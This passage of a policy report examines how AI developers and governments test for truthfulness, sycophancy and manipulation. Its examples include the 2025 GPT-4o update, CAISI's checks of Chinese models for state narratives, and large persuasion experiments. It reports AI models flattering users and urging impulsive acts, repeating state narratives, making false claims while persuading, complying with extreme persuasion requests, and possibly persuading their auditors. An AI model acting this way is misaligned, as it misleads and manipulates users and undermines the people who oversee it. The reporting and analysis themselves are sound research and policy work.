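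xAI kept the threshold in its December revision, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), and removed it in the version that took effect on 30 June 2026. That version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), does not mention MASK or set any numerical limit on dishonesty. xAI still promises to train its models against deception and sycophancy, and to release a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. The old threshold was so lenient that removing it cost little protection, but outsiders could check whether a model had met it. A limit of 5 percent on the revised test would have been far stricter, and both 2026 models would have passed.

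xAI's June framework takes its four main risks from the compulsory list in the EU's Code of Practice. It treats deception as a tendency that makes one of them, loss of control, more likely. The Code seems to treat hallucination similarly, as a possible source of risk. A chatbot that invents court cases could cause people to lose lawsuits without affecting any of the four risks. The developer would then decide whether the problem is systemic.

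### The sycophantic version of GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April the company had noticed a problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

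OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, describes the review in unusual detail. The update had gone through these checks:

- Automated tests measured mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness.
- Employees experienced in model design talked to the model in what OpenAI informally called "vibe checks".
- Safety tests, which could block the launch, mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
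- An A/B test gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage.

For potentially frontier models, OpenAI also tested for severe dangers such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons. It had tests for hallucination and deception, but mainly used them to track progress. No launch test measured sycophancy, even though the company's Model Spec already discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

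Some expert testers noticed that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. OpenAI weighed this vague unease against good test scores and a successful user trial, and launched the model because the users liked it. It later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor way to detect sycophancy because people often like being flattered. OpenAI had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it had partly trained the model to win the approval that the test measured. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* quotes Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, as saying that the company "didn't bake in enough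 nuance" when it used this feedback.

After the failure, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It would block a launch based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even if an A/B test looked good. Under this rule, testers' unease about GPT-4o could have stopped the update before anyone had found a way to measure the problem.

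OpenAI has not added the promise to its Preparedness Framework, and in September 2026 it was still linking to the April 2025 version. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 has no category for sycophancy or hallucination either. OpenAI may apply the rule in its internal launch procedures, but it is unclear whether a sycophancy or hallucination result has ever stopped a model from launching.

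OpenAI has since delayed at least one launch, GPT-6.1 Astra's in September 2026, because of the model's behaviour. The delay fits the wording of the 2025 promise. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a security problem, so the case doesn't show that OpenAI would delay a model for flattering people or giving them false answers.

### Truthfulness as a condition of federal purchasing

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for language models that US federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires a model to be nonpartisan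 and not to manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers also must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, issued the detailed rules that December under its director, Russell Vought. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) required agencies to put both principles into new contracts for language models and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. Agencies should also amend existing contracts where practicable. The rules do not bind national security systems, and agencies that use a free open-source model only need to set up procedures for checking it. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

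An agency must ask the seller for its acceptable use policy, instructions for users, a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, and a model, system or data card. If the agency wants more assurance, it can ask how the developer trained the model to be factual, which content its filters block, and whether the developer modified it to comply with another government's rules. It can also ask for test scores on bias, honesty or accuracy. One suggested test uses pairs of political questions, much like xAI's test for epistemic bias.

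The guidance does not require agencies to test models themselves or set a minimum score. A seller could supply a system card with a poor honesty result and still meet the request for documents, although the agency could decide that the model failed the truth-seeking principle. The main penalty is termination for default, which the agency can impose if users find violations and the seller refuses to correct them. The guidance tells agencies to make the relevant terms a condition of payment, so a seller has reason to take complaints seriously.

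Agencies have begun to apply the rules. The Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter issued to its purchasing staff in May, covers all new solicitations and orders for language models. CAISSI could supply the testing that the guidance lacks. NIST announced that the centre, then called CAISI, had agreed to support evaluations at the purchasing stage for USAi, a service that gives federal agencies access to AI models. But OMB's guidance explicitly excludes the development of general testing methods, so it does not require the centre to create a test of truth-seeking.

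### State narratives in Chinese models

CAISI treated truthfulness as a security matter when it evaluated models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released on 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Most of the 19 benchmarks measured performance, but the centre also measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. The test used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, in English and Chinese, according to the security news site iHLS.

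DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. NIST's summary gives this ratio without the underlying rates, so it is hard to interpret. The rates could be 8 percent for DeepSeek and 2 percent for the American models, which would be an occasional fault, or 80 percent and 20 percent, which would be a serious problem in all the models.

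The centre published rates when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, that November. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* gives a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of the party's talking points that a model's answer agrees with. Kimi scored about 26 percent in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. An American official who tested the model only in English would therefore have missed most of the problem. The centre had added questions since the DeepSeek report, so the two reports' scores are not comparable.

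The centre's alignment score measures agreement with a government, not falsehood. If an official claim about falling poverty in China is accurate, a truthful model should agree with it. The centre called the September narratives inaccurate and misleading, but its definition of the score does not require a talking point to be false. Unless the centre excluded all accurate claims, a score of zero from a model that answered every question would suggest that the model had rejected some true ones.

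Later evaluations focused on other subjects. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, released on 1 May 2026, covered cyber skills, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning, mathematics and cost, but did not score state narratives. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* had a stated scope of capabilities, security and safeguards. CAISI may have continued the narrative tests without publishing them, since it is still required under its 2025 instructions to look for foreign influence in adversaries' systems.

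*Guided Intelligence*, published by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which counters foreign influence campaigns, found that developers who built products on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance embedded in those models. A Swedish student could use a chatbot with a local name and receive the Chinese government's account of an event without knowing where the underlying model came from. Evidence from a second government also makes it harder to dismiss the American findings as a product of commercial rivalry.

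### The order to remove misinformation from NIST's guidance

In the same month that Trump required federal models to be truthful, he directed NIST in his AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation from its risk framework. The revision was still unfinished in March 2026, and it is unclear whether NIST has completed it since.

The two instructions are compatible if officials object to the government judging citizens' speech but care about what its own software tells them. Still, a voluntary framework cannot stop anyone from speaking. NIST could still measure false answers if the word were removed, but organisations that use the guide to decide what to check would lose a reminder to look for them. xAI, for example, evaluates NIST's framework during its annual reviews, according to xAI's June 2026 framework.

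### Whether a state body that judges truth will judge politics

A government tester chooses the questions and decides which answers are correct, while working for politicians who have an interest in both. The American cases give some support to the fear that politics will influence these decisions. Trump's order presents bias as a problem of "woke" AI, which is a complaint from one political side. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the DeepSeek evaluation to announce that "American AI dominates", although it was supposed to be neutral. China's output tests, which penalize outputs that harm the "national image", are a much more extreme example.

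The federal purchasing rules are less intrusive than the order's title suggests. They contain no list of approved facts, and the ban on partisan judgements applies to both the left and the right. The danger is in how officials enforce them. Suppose an agency complains that a model's account of an election dispute violates the truth-seeking principle. The seller could defend the answer and risk losing the contract, but many sellers would quietly change it. A later administration could use the same clause to demand the opposite answer.

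Leaving truthfulness out of a mandate does not make the mandate apolitical, however. The instruction to delete references to misinformation from NIST's guidance was a political decision about what reviewers should examine. Many false answers, such as a wrong drug dose or train time, would also cause little political dispute. A government body could check for these using ordinary reference works and exclude questions on which informed people disagree.

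Tests of honesty and sycophancy need even less official judgement. In the tobacco example, the tester can compare two answers from the same model without ruling on whether smoking causes cancer. A test for bias can compare answers to opposing versions of a question. Someone still has to choose what to ask, but outsiders can check that choice if the body publishes the questions.

These methods do not work well against state narratives. A model that learned only the official account of an event might repeat it with or without pressure, and so pass the honesty test. To find the problem, a reviewer has to compare the answer with what happened, which raises the political difficulty again if the event is disputed. CAISI could reduce this difficulty by publishing its questions and the evidence for each answer, and by applying the same method to several governments. Changing only the list of talking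 points would let the alignment score measure how often American models repeat those of the US government.

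## Persuasion, manipulation and harm to public knowledge

A chatbot can give a million voters a misleading account of a local hospital at little more cost than misleading one, and can adjust its argument to each of them. If it misled only one voter, a neighbour might correct her the next day. But a neighbour who uses the same chatbot has probably heard the same account, so asking around no longer corrects the mistake. People who learn that machines write convincing posts may also start to doubt accurate ones. They may then struggle to tell a real nurse who warns about the hospital from the fake residents in the invented campaign.

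In experiments with tens of thousands of people, researchers have tested how far a single conversation with a chatbot shifts opinions and how much personal tailoring adds. Their claims about what happens when a society relies on a few models, or stops trusting true information, are still mostly conjecture, because they cannot assign one country to depend on three chatbots for a decade and a similar country to do without them.

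### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments run from December 2024 to May 2025 with 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers also varied the model's strategy, for example by telling it to use stories, moral appeals, or facts and evidence.

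Models told to use facts and evidence were the most persuasive, shifting opinion by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than those told only to be persuasive. Talking to a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from one.

Personal tailoring added only 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and trained others on data that included age, gender and party. Other research has found larger effects. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, cites work in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, and suggests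 that the disagreement may come partly from different definitions of personalization.

A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than how its developer had trained it after the main phase. The researchers estimated that ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equally large, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also made a small open model about as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. They generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model rated most persuasive. A review body that examines only frontier models could miss a system like this, although the second model here was itself a version of GPT-4o.

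The more persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. An AI fact-checker rated 81 percent of 466,769 claims accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. But when the models were told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78 to 62 percent, and GPT-4.5's fell from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30 percent of its claims inaccurate.

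The false claims were probably a by-product of this persuasiveness, not its cause. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce 25 claims in one conversation runs out of good ones. A truthfulness test could catch a model that makes false claims, but not one that persuades equally well with carefully selected true ones.

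### Chatbots against trained persuaders

A second set of experiments compared AI with people who persuade for a living or for sport. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were writing to a human or a machine. The first three of the four experiments concerned British policy and produced these results:

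| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | About 13 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their slight improvement could have been due to chance. No human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average.

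The gap seems to come mainly from speed. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a partner's claims that were false also had almost no correlation with whether participants felt that the partner had lied or made things up. This makes it less likely that audiences will protect themselves by noticing bad information.

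The fourth experiment measured behaviour by asking participants how much of a £1 bonus they would give to Save the Children after talking either to an AI model or to a canvasser from a company that had raised money for the charity. Those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more on average than people who had a neutral chat, and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. Donating part of a small bonus is a much smaller step than changing one's vote.

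The setting favoured the AI in some respects. Everyone communicated in writing, and the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text and did not know the people they were trying to persuade. A doctor who already has a patient's trust might do much better than a champion debater.

### From one conversation to an electorate

Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

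Judging by these numbers, how many people a chatbot reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is. Suppose a campaign in a hypothetical country of 50 million voters gets 1 percent of them to have one long conversation with its chatbot. If the opinions of these 500,000 people are still shifted by 1.9 points at the election, the national average moves by 0.019 points. Now suppose that 20 million voters use the same general-purpose assistant, and that a slight slant in its answers moves each of them by half a point. The average then moves by 0.2 points, about ten times as much, even though no single conversation would alarm a tester.

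Nobody knows whether a slant of that kind would have such an effect over years of ordinary use. The effects of repeated conversations might add up, or people might stop paying attention. Participants in the policy experiments were paid and typically spent 14 minutes on a conversation. According to the 2025 study, few people are likely to do the same voluntarily. But people who ask an assistant about taxes, illnesses and the news already start conversations with it without a campaign prompting them.

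Reliance on a few models would also give their developers power. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides in an election had equal access to the best AI, its developer could tilt the result by deciding which positions the model would argue for. They add that cheap persuasion could help a small charity compete with a rich one, and that a persuasive chatbot that stuck to accurate information could leave people better informed than the political advertising it replaced.

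There is even less evidence on trust. The 2026 study cites research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive, so people do not seem to discount machine-written arguments automatically. That research concerns trust in the labelled message. Neither set of experiments tested whether years of fake residents and fake recordings would make people dismiss real ones.

### AISI's research on human influence

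AISI staff worked on both sets of experiments, and the institute supported the second. Kyle's letter saying that AISI would not focus on freedom of speech came in February 2025, in the middle of the first set. The second set began eight months later, so the work continued after the institute changed its name.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) presents persuasion and manipulation as a security risk. *Our Research Agenda*, which includes human influence, introduces the institute's work by referring to "serious security risks" that the country must address to build public trust. The 2026 study's examples fit this description and include disinformation, scams, and AI systems that persuade the people who audit them. The last example connects persuasion with loss of control, which has always been in AISI's remit.

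Kyle could reasonably say that this work does not concern freedom of speech, because the researchers measured how machines can change people's opinions and did not rule on what citizens may say. The 2025 experiments also used a politically balanced set of issues. But the researchers had to judge the accuracy of hundreds of thousands of claims in political arguments, which is close to the role Kyle seemed anxious to avoid. Their judgments have probably caused little controversy because a machine made the claims and no one was penalized for them.

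AISI also treats some of its data as hazardous. It doesn't allow researchers to share most of the conversations with third parties, partly because they contain personal information and partly because someone could train a more persuasive model on transcripts labelled with their effects.

The institute's work on how AI influences people goes beyond political persuasion. In June 2026 it released RealityTest, a benchmark in five languages that tests whether AI systems disclose what they are when users ask (UK AI Security Institute, list of publications). A chatbot posing as a local resident in the hospital campaign would fail if it denied being a machine. In a talk to AI safety researchers, AISI researcher Anna Gausen described studies of persuasion, deception and emotional attachment with nearly 100,000 participants in total (Gausen, *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*).

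### Three decisions on scope

In 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU's Code of Practice differed on whether to count persuasion among the most serious risks, partly because they were defining different things.

Persuasion includes any attempt to change someone's beliefs or behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as persuasion that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion offers evidence openly and lets the listener weigh it. By this definition, a chatbot that uses sound statistics to argue for closing a hospital is persuading rationally, while one that poses as a frightened neighbour is manipulating. A chatbot that gives false statistics by mistake is harder to classify, because it misleads the listener, but not deliberately.

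OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework tracked four risks, including persuasion, which the company removed in April 2025. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion risks through its Model Spec, limits on the use of its tools for "political campaigning or lobbying", and investigations of misuse (OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*). A gradual change in public opinion would not easily have met the framework's new criteria anyway, because it causes no deaths directly and can be reversed.

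This decision replaced a test before release with rules on use. The rules can stop the hospital campaign only if OpenAI notices it, and because they apply to customers, they don't cover a slant in ChatGPT's own answers. The Model Spec does cover such a slant, but OpenAI acknowledges in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that the Spec is partly a target. In May 2026 OpenAI brought harmful manipulation back into a formal document, its Frontier Governance Framework, but without capability tiers. The Preparedness Framework no longer calls for OpenAI to measure persuasion, but outside researchers tested two OpenAI models as persuaders in the 2026 experiments.

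**Google DeepMind**, by contrast, added a threshold in September 2025 for models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in certain high-stakes contexts, where this could reasonably result in additional harm on a severe scale. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the threshold put into practice the company's research on how generative AI manipulates people. Google DeepMind still labels the threshold exploratory. It recommends the same level of security for models that reach it as for those that reach its weapons or cyber thresholds, but argues against more burdensome measures because manipulation does its harm more slowly and society can defend itself. Under OpenAI's criteria, the same slowness is a reason to exclude a risk.

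The tests behind the threshold involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in nine studies on public policy, finance and health. Participants gave an opinion, then either read one-sided information cards or talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. The researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics in one version, while in the other they gave it the goal without prescribing those tactics and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. Participants could then act on their opinion, including by committing money.

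The model could change both beliefs and behaviour. It used manipulative tactics most often when told to, but using them more often did not consistently make it more successful. A company therefore can't replace human trials with a count of manipulative phrases in transcripts. Results also differed between countries and subjects. King (2026) reports in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the model was least effective on health, where the test concerned dietary supplements. She cautions that behaviour in a controlled study does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

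Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concluded that the model had not reached the manipulation threshold or the lower early-warning score. The model was more effective than the information cards but not significantly more effective than earlier models. The lower Tracked Capability Levels that the company added in April 2026 do not cover manipulation.

A model can fall below this threshold and still readily comply with requests to manipulate. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any persuasion request in the test, which includes topics such as radicalization, without any attempt to bypass its safeguards. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics. Google, which has a manipulation threshold, therefore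 had a more compliant model than OpenAI, which had dropped persuasion from its main framework. Google's threshold measures how well a model can change minds. King wrote that the company separately tests its safeguards on subjects such as terrorism.

In July 2025, the EU Code made harmful manipulation one of the four risks it requires companies to assess. It describes this as strategically distorting beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal tailoring. The concern is greatest in long exchanges and where people cannot reasonably detect the influence. The Code's stated reason is that AI capable of such manipulation could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights. Unlike OpenAI's severity criterion, this reason does not depend on a number of deaths or a sum of money.

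The Code largely lets the developer choose the test, which may be a benchmark, a simulation or a study with human participants. It sets no numerical limit on how far a model may shift opinion. A company could report results from a trial with 10,000 people or from a test in which one AI model tries to persuade another. The AI Office can now challenge a weak test.

Google's threshold and the Code might not cover the hospital campaign, because one town's voters are hardly a large population and the closure of one hospital would probably not be harm on a severe scale. OpenAI's rule against political campaigning would clearly cover it, even though OpenAI does the least testing for persuasion before release.

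### Harms without a manipulator

These approaches mostly concern people who use a model to change other people's minds. A model can also harm its users and public knowledge when nobody is trying to persuade anyone. A lonely user may come to depend on a chatbot's company. A junior doctor who always asks an AI assistant for the diagnosis may lose the ability to notice when it is wrong. If 200 students ask the same model for arguments about a new railway, they may all get the same three good ones, and the class will then discuss those instead of the dozens the students might have found separately.

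None of these people has a false belief that a fact-checker could identify, and the assistant may have been honest. The Code's word "strategic" and Google's focus on misuse make such cases hard to include. These cases also develop over months, while a pre-release test usually lasts minutes.

Some evidence on dependence comes from AISI's long-term studies. According to the summary of Gausen's talk, participants sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less, and emotional conversations brought no lasting benefit to their wellbeing. Participants became most attached to models that sought a relationship to a moderate degree, so a tester who looked only for extreme behaviour could approve these models. Gausen argued that training a model on users' short-term preferences may select for features that create attachment, much as OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings contributed to sycophancy in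 GPT-4o.

Claims that AI assistants weaken people's judgement need more caution. A person who stops doing mental arithmetic because of a calculator has lost a skill but may make fewer mistakes. The 2026 persuasion study cites research in which chatbots increased people's political knowledge as much as their own internet searches did. This is good evidence about what people learn from an assistant, but it doesn't show how well they would judge a claim without one.

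The 2026 International AI Safety Report covers more of these harms than the company frameworks do. It discusses influence and manipulation as a form of malicious use, and has a separate section on human autonomy that includes reliance on AI, weaker critical thinking and companion chatbots. It has no separate section on whether AI narrows the range of views people hold. The report summarizes evidence for governments and places no duties on developers, so a company can agree with its account of reliance on AI without testing for it.

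The EU's Digital Services Act imposes duties on online services, not on models as such. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce systemic risks, which include effects on elections, civic discourse, media pluralism and mental wellbeing. An independent auditor checks their compliance every year, and fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover. The law's explanatory text mentions designs that may encourage addictive behaviour, so the law can cover dependence. Its reference to media pluralism also gives regulators some basis for asking about the range of views people see. The law does not list weaker independent judgement as a risk.

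How the law applies to a chatbot depends largely on how people reach it. If a large social network builds an assistant into its service, the network has to consider the assistant in its risk assessment. A chatbot that searches the web might count as a search engine, but one that only talks to its user doesn't fit the law's categories well. A companion app with 10 million European users would also be well below the size threshold, even if those users became very attached to it.

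## Arguments for narrow and for wide remits

People disagree about whether the bodies that test models for weapons and cyber-attack risks should also deal with false medical answers and voter manipulation, and whether anyone else will if they don't. Hardly anyone in this debate argues that these problems are harmless.

### Security and censorship

When Peter Kyle renamed Britain's institute in February 2025, he said its new focus would protect people from those who would "use AI against our institutions, democratic values and way of life", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said security had been its focus from the start. A spokesperson for Kyle's department told UKTN that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute".

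Kyle's phrase about democratic values covers more than weapons and hacking. It would include a foreign government that used chatbots to mislead voters, because there is an attacker, but not a popular assistant that misled the same voters by mistake, even if it misled more of them. Whether a remit based on security covers a harm therefore depends partly on whether someone intended it.

Howard Lutnick's argument for the American change concerned government power. After complaining about censorship, he promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. But the institute he was renaming could not limit anyone, because its standards and tests were voluntary. Carvao (2025) called Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because he also promised to hold commercial systems to national security standards.

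### Scarce expertise and clear tests

A better argument for a narrow remit is the one made in 2023 by the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, that only governments can run evaluations related to national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. A university cannot compare a model's advice with classified weapons research, for example. On this view, the institute should spend its time on such evaluations and leave to others the tests they can run, such as checking whether a chatbot gives the right election date.

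AISI also has a lot of testing to do. It had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That is more than one a month since its founding, and each new model can require new tests.

However, experts are not interchangeable, so AISI would hire someone new to check a model's answers about elections rather than take a biologist off pathogens. A new subject would therefore compete with the old ones mainly for money, computing power and time with unreleased models. Money is less scarce than it was, at least in Britain. The November 2026 budget provided another £500 million for purposes that include testing frontier AI, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to 10 Downing Street. Time with a model may be harder to obtain, because a developer that wants to launch in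 three weeks will not delay so that testers can cover more subjects.

A narrow remit also makes it easier to judge the institute's work. Members of Parliament can ask how many models it tested for the ability to help with cyber-attacks and what it found, but they would struggle to find out whether it had protected public knowledge. Yet AISI's remit already includes loss of control, for which nobody had good tests when the institute began, so researchers had to develop them. They could also develop tests for some of the excluded harms, although a minister would have to fund several years of research before knowing whether the tests worked.

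### Surviving a change of government

Supporters of a narrow remit can also argue that politicians of all parties want protection from biological weapons, while many distrust officials who study misinformation. A body that avoids the disputed subjects should therefore last longer.

The British record fits this argument but does not prove it. AISI has now served three prime ministers, and Andy Burnham is offering its expertise to other countries. But AISI still had its wider official remit when it survived the change from Rishi Sunak to Keir Starmer in July 2024, and Kyle narrowed that remit seven months later.

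In the United States, Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI but kept the AI Safety Institute. When it was renamed in 2025, FedScoop judged that its primary role was "more or less the same". A review body's core technical work can evidently survive a change to a hostile government.

The centre's independence survived less well. In an August 2026 letter to Lutnick, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, cited reports that the White House had forced out both directors who left the centre that year, and that officials had blocked it from publishing model assessments (Khanna 2026). He also complained that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda in Chinese models, although Trump's AI Action Plan had asked for them. Khanna is a political opponent of the administration and relied partly on press reports. Still,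 these events suggest that a narrow remit can protect a body from abolition without protecting its staff or its right to publish.

The propaganda findings also show how easily officials can drop work on content. Under the plan, the centre was to publish them "as appropriate", which left the decision to the government. The centre continued to publish on cyber-attacks, including a joint July assessment with AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

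### Power over opinion

The risk that a state body will rule on political opinion depends on its powers as well as the topics it reviews. If an institute publishes a poor honesty score for a model, the company can dispute the score and release the model anyway. But a regulator that can block a launch could get the company to change how its chatbot describes a disputed election just by reviewing the model slowly.

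A legislature could reduce this risk by giving a body strong powers over a few well-defined dangers and only the power to test and publish on the rest. It could also limit the wider tests to questions with settled answers, or to comparisons between a model's own answers. Neither rule would satisfy someone who thinks the government should not study citizens' information at all. But if the subject is left entirely to developers, they decide what millions of people hear, and voters cannot remove them.

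### Full Fact and the Ada Lovelace Institute

Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, made a similar point about the British change. He called security and transparency "mutually reinforcing pillars" of public confidence in AI. He argued that if the government stopped examining what data developers use to train their models, it would leave those decisions to the most powerful internet platforms. His argument connects false output with training data, which the government had said much less about.

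Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group on data and AI, feared that the narrower approach would leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". He said the government had previously promised to tackle these harms through the AI Safety Institute. Sunak had said in 2023 that it would explore risks including "social harms like bias and misinformation".

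Birtwistle also cited scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that ignoring such risks could turn the public against AI. These examples are a better argument for regulation than for a wider AISI remit. The best-known scandals over automated government decisions in Australia and the Netherlands involved much simpler systems than frontier models, so a laboratory that tested only the newest chatbots would have missed them.

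The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) called for AISI to test systems in the settings where people use them, together with the regulators for those sectors, and for legal powers to replace the voluntary arrangements. A hospital chatbot that gives accurate answers in a laboratory can still cause harm if nurses read only the first line of its answers. By July 2026 the institute wanted a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The institute praised AISI's technical ability but found its work disconnected from regulatory action.

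### The Joint Committee on Human Rights

The most detailed British proposal for a wide remit came from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of MPs and members of the House of Lords, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026). The committee called the existing law "patchy and confused" and asked for an AI bill and a new regulator. It found that companies that develop models have too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses that use them, which are often in a worse position to prevent harm.

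The new regulator would test AI systems, approve high-risk uses in advance, and block or withdraw systems that posed unacceptable risks. It would also publish compulsory codes, punish companies that broke them, and order remedies for individuals who could not afford a lawsuit. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* adds that the committee would keep AISI as a separate body with a basis in statute. Developers would have to submit new powerful models to it for testing.

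This wide remit would cover every sector of the economy, but the committee concentrated on equality, privacy and the right to a remedy. It did not make false answers or public knowledge a main subject, although it proposed banning subliminal techniques and requiring companies to disclose where their data came from. A chatbot that gave every voter the same wrong registration deadline would not discriminate against anyone or reveal private information. The new regulator might still take up the case, but its staff would have to argue that it fell within the remit.

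The government replied in November only that it would keep the law under review, and did not commit to the bill, the regulator or a statute for AISI, according to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. In an earlier response, described in Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, it had promised to put AISI on a statutory footing and to consult on binding rules for the most powerful models.

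### Why shared facts matter in other emergencies

Supporters of a wide remit also argue that epistemic harm makes other dangers worse. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines epistemic security as a society's ability to protect the ways it produces, distributes and assesses reliable information. In a crisis such as a pandemic, many people have to act together. If they cannot agree on what is happening or whom to believe, they act late or work against one another.

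Seger and colleagues describe several pressures on this ability. Publishers competing for attention may sacrifice truth to get it. Closed communities form around shared beliefs and reject information that challenges them. New technology also makes it harder to judge whether a source deserves trust. The team later applied its argument to Covid-19. CSER's *Tackling misinformation during crisis* describes how false claims about cures, face coverings and the virus's origin made a united response harder.

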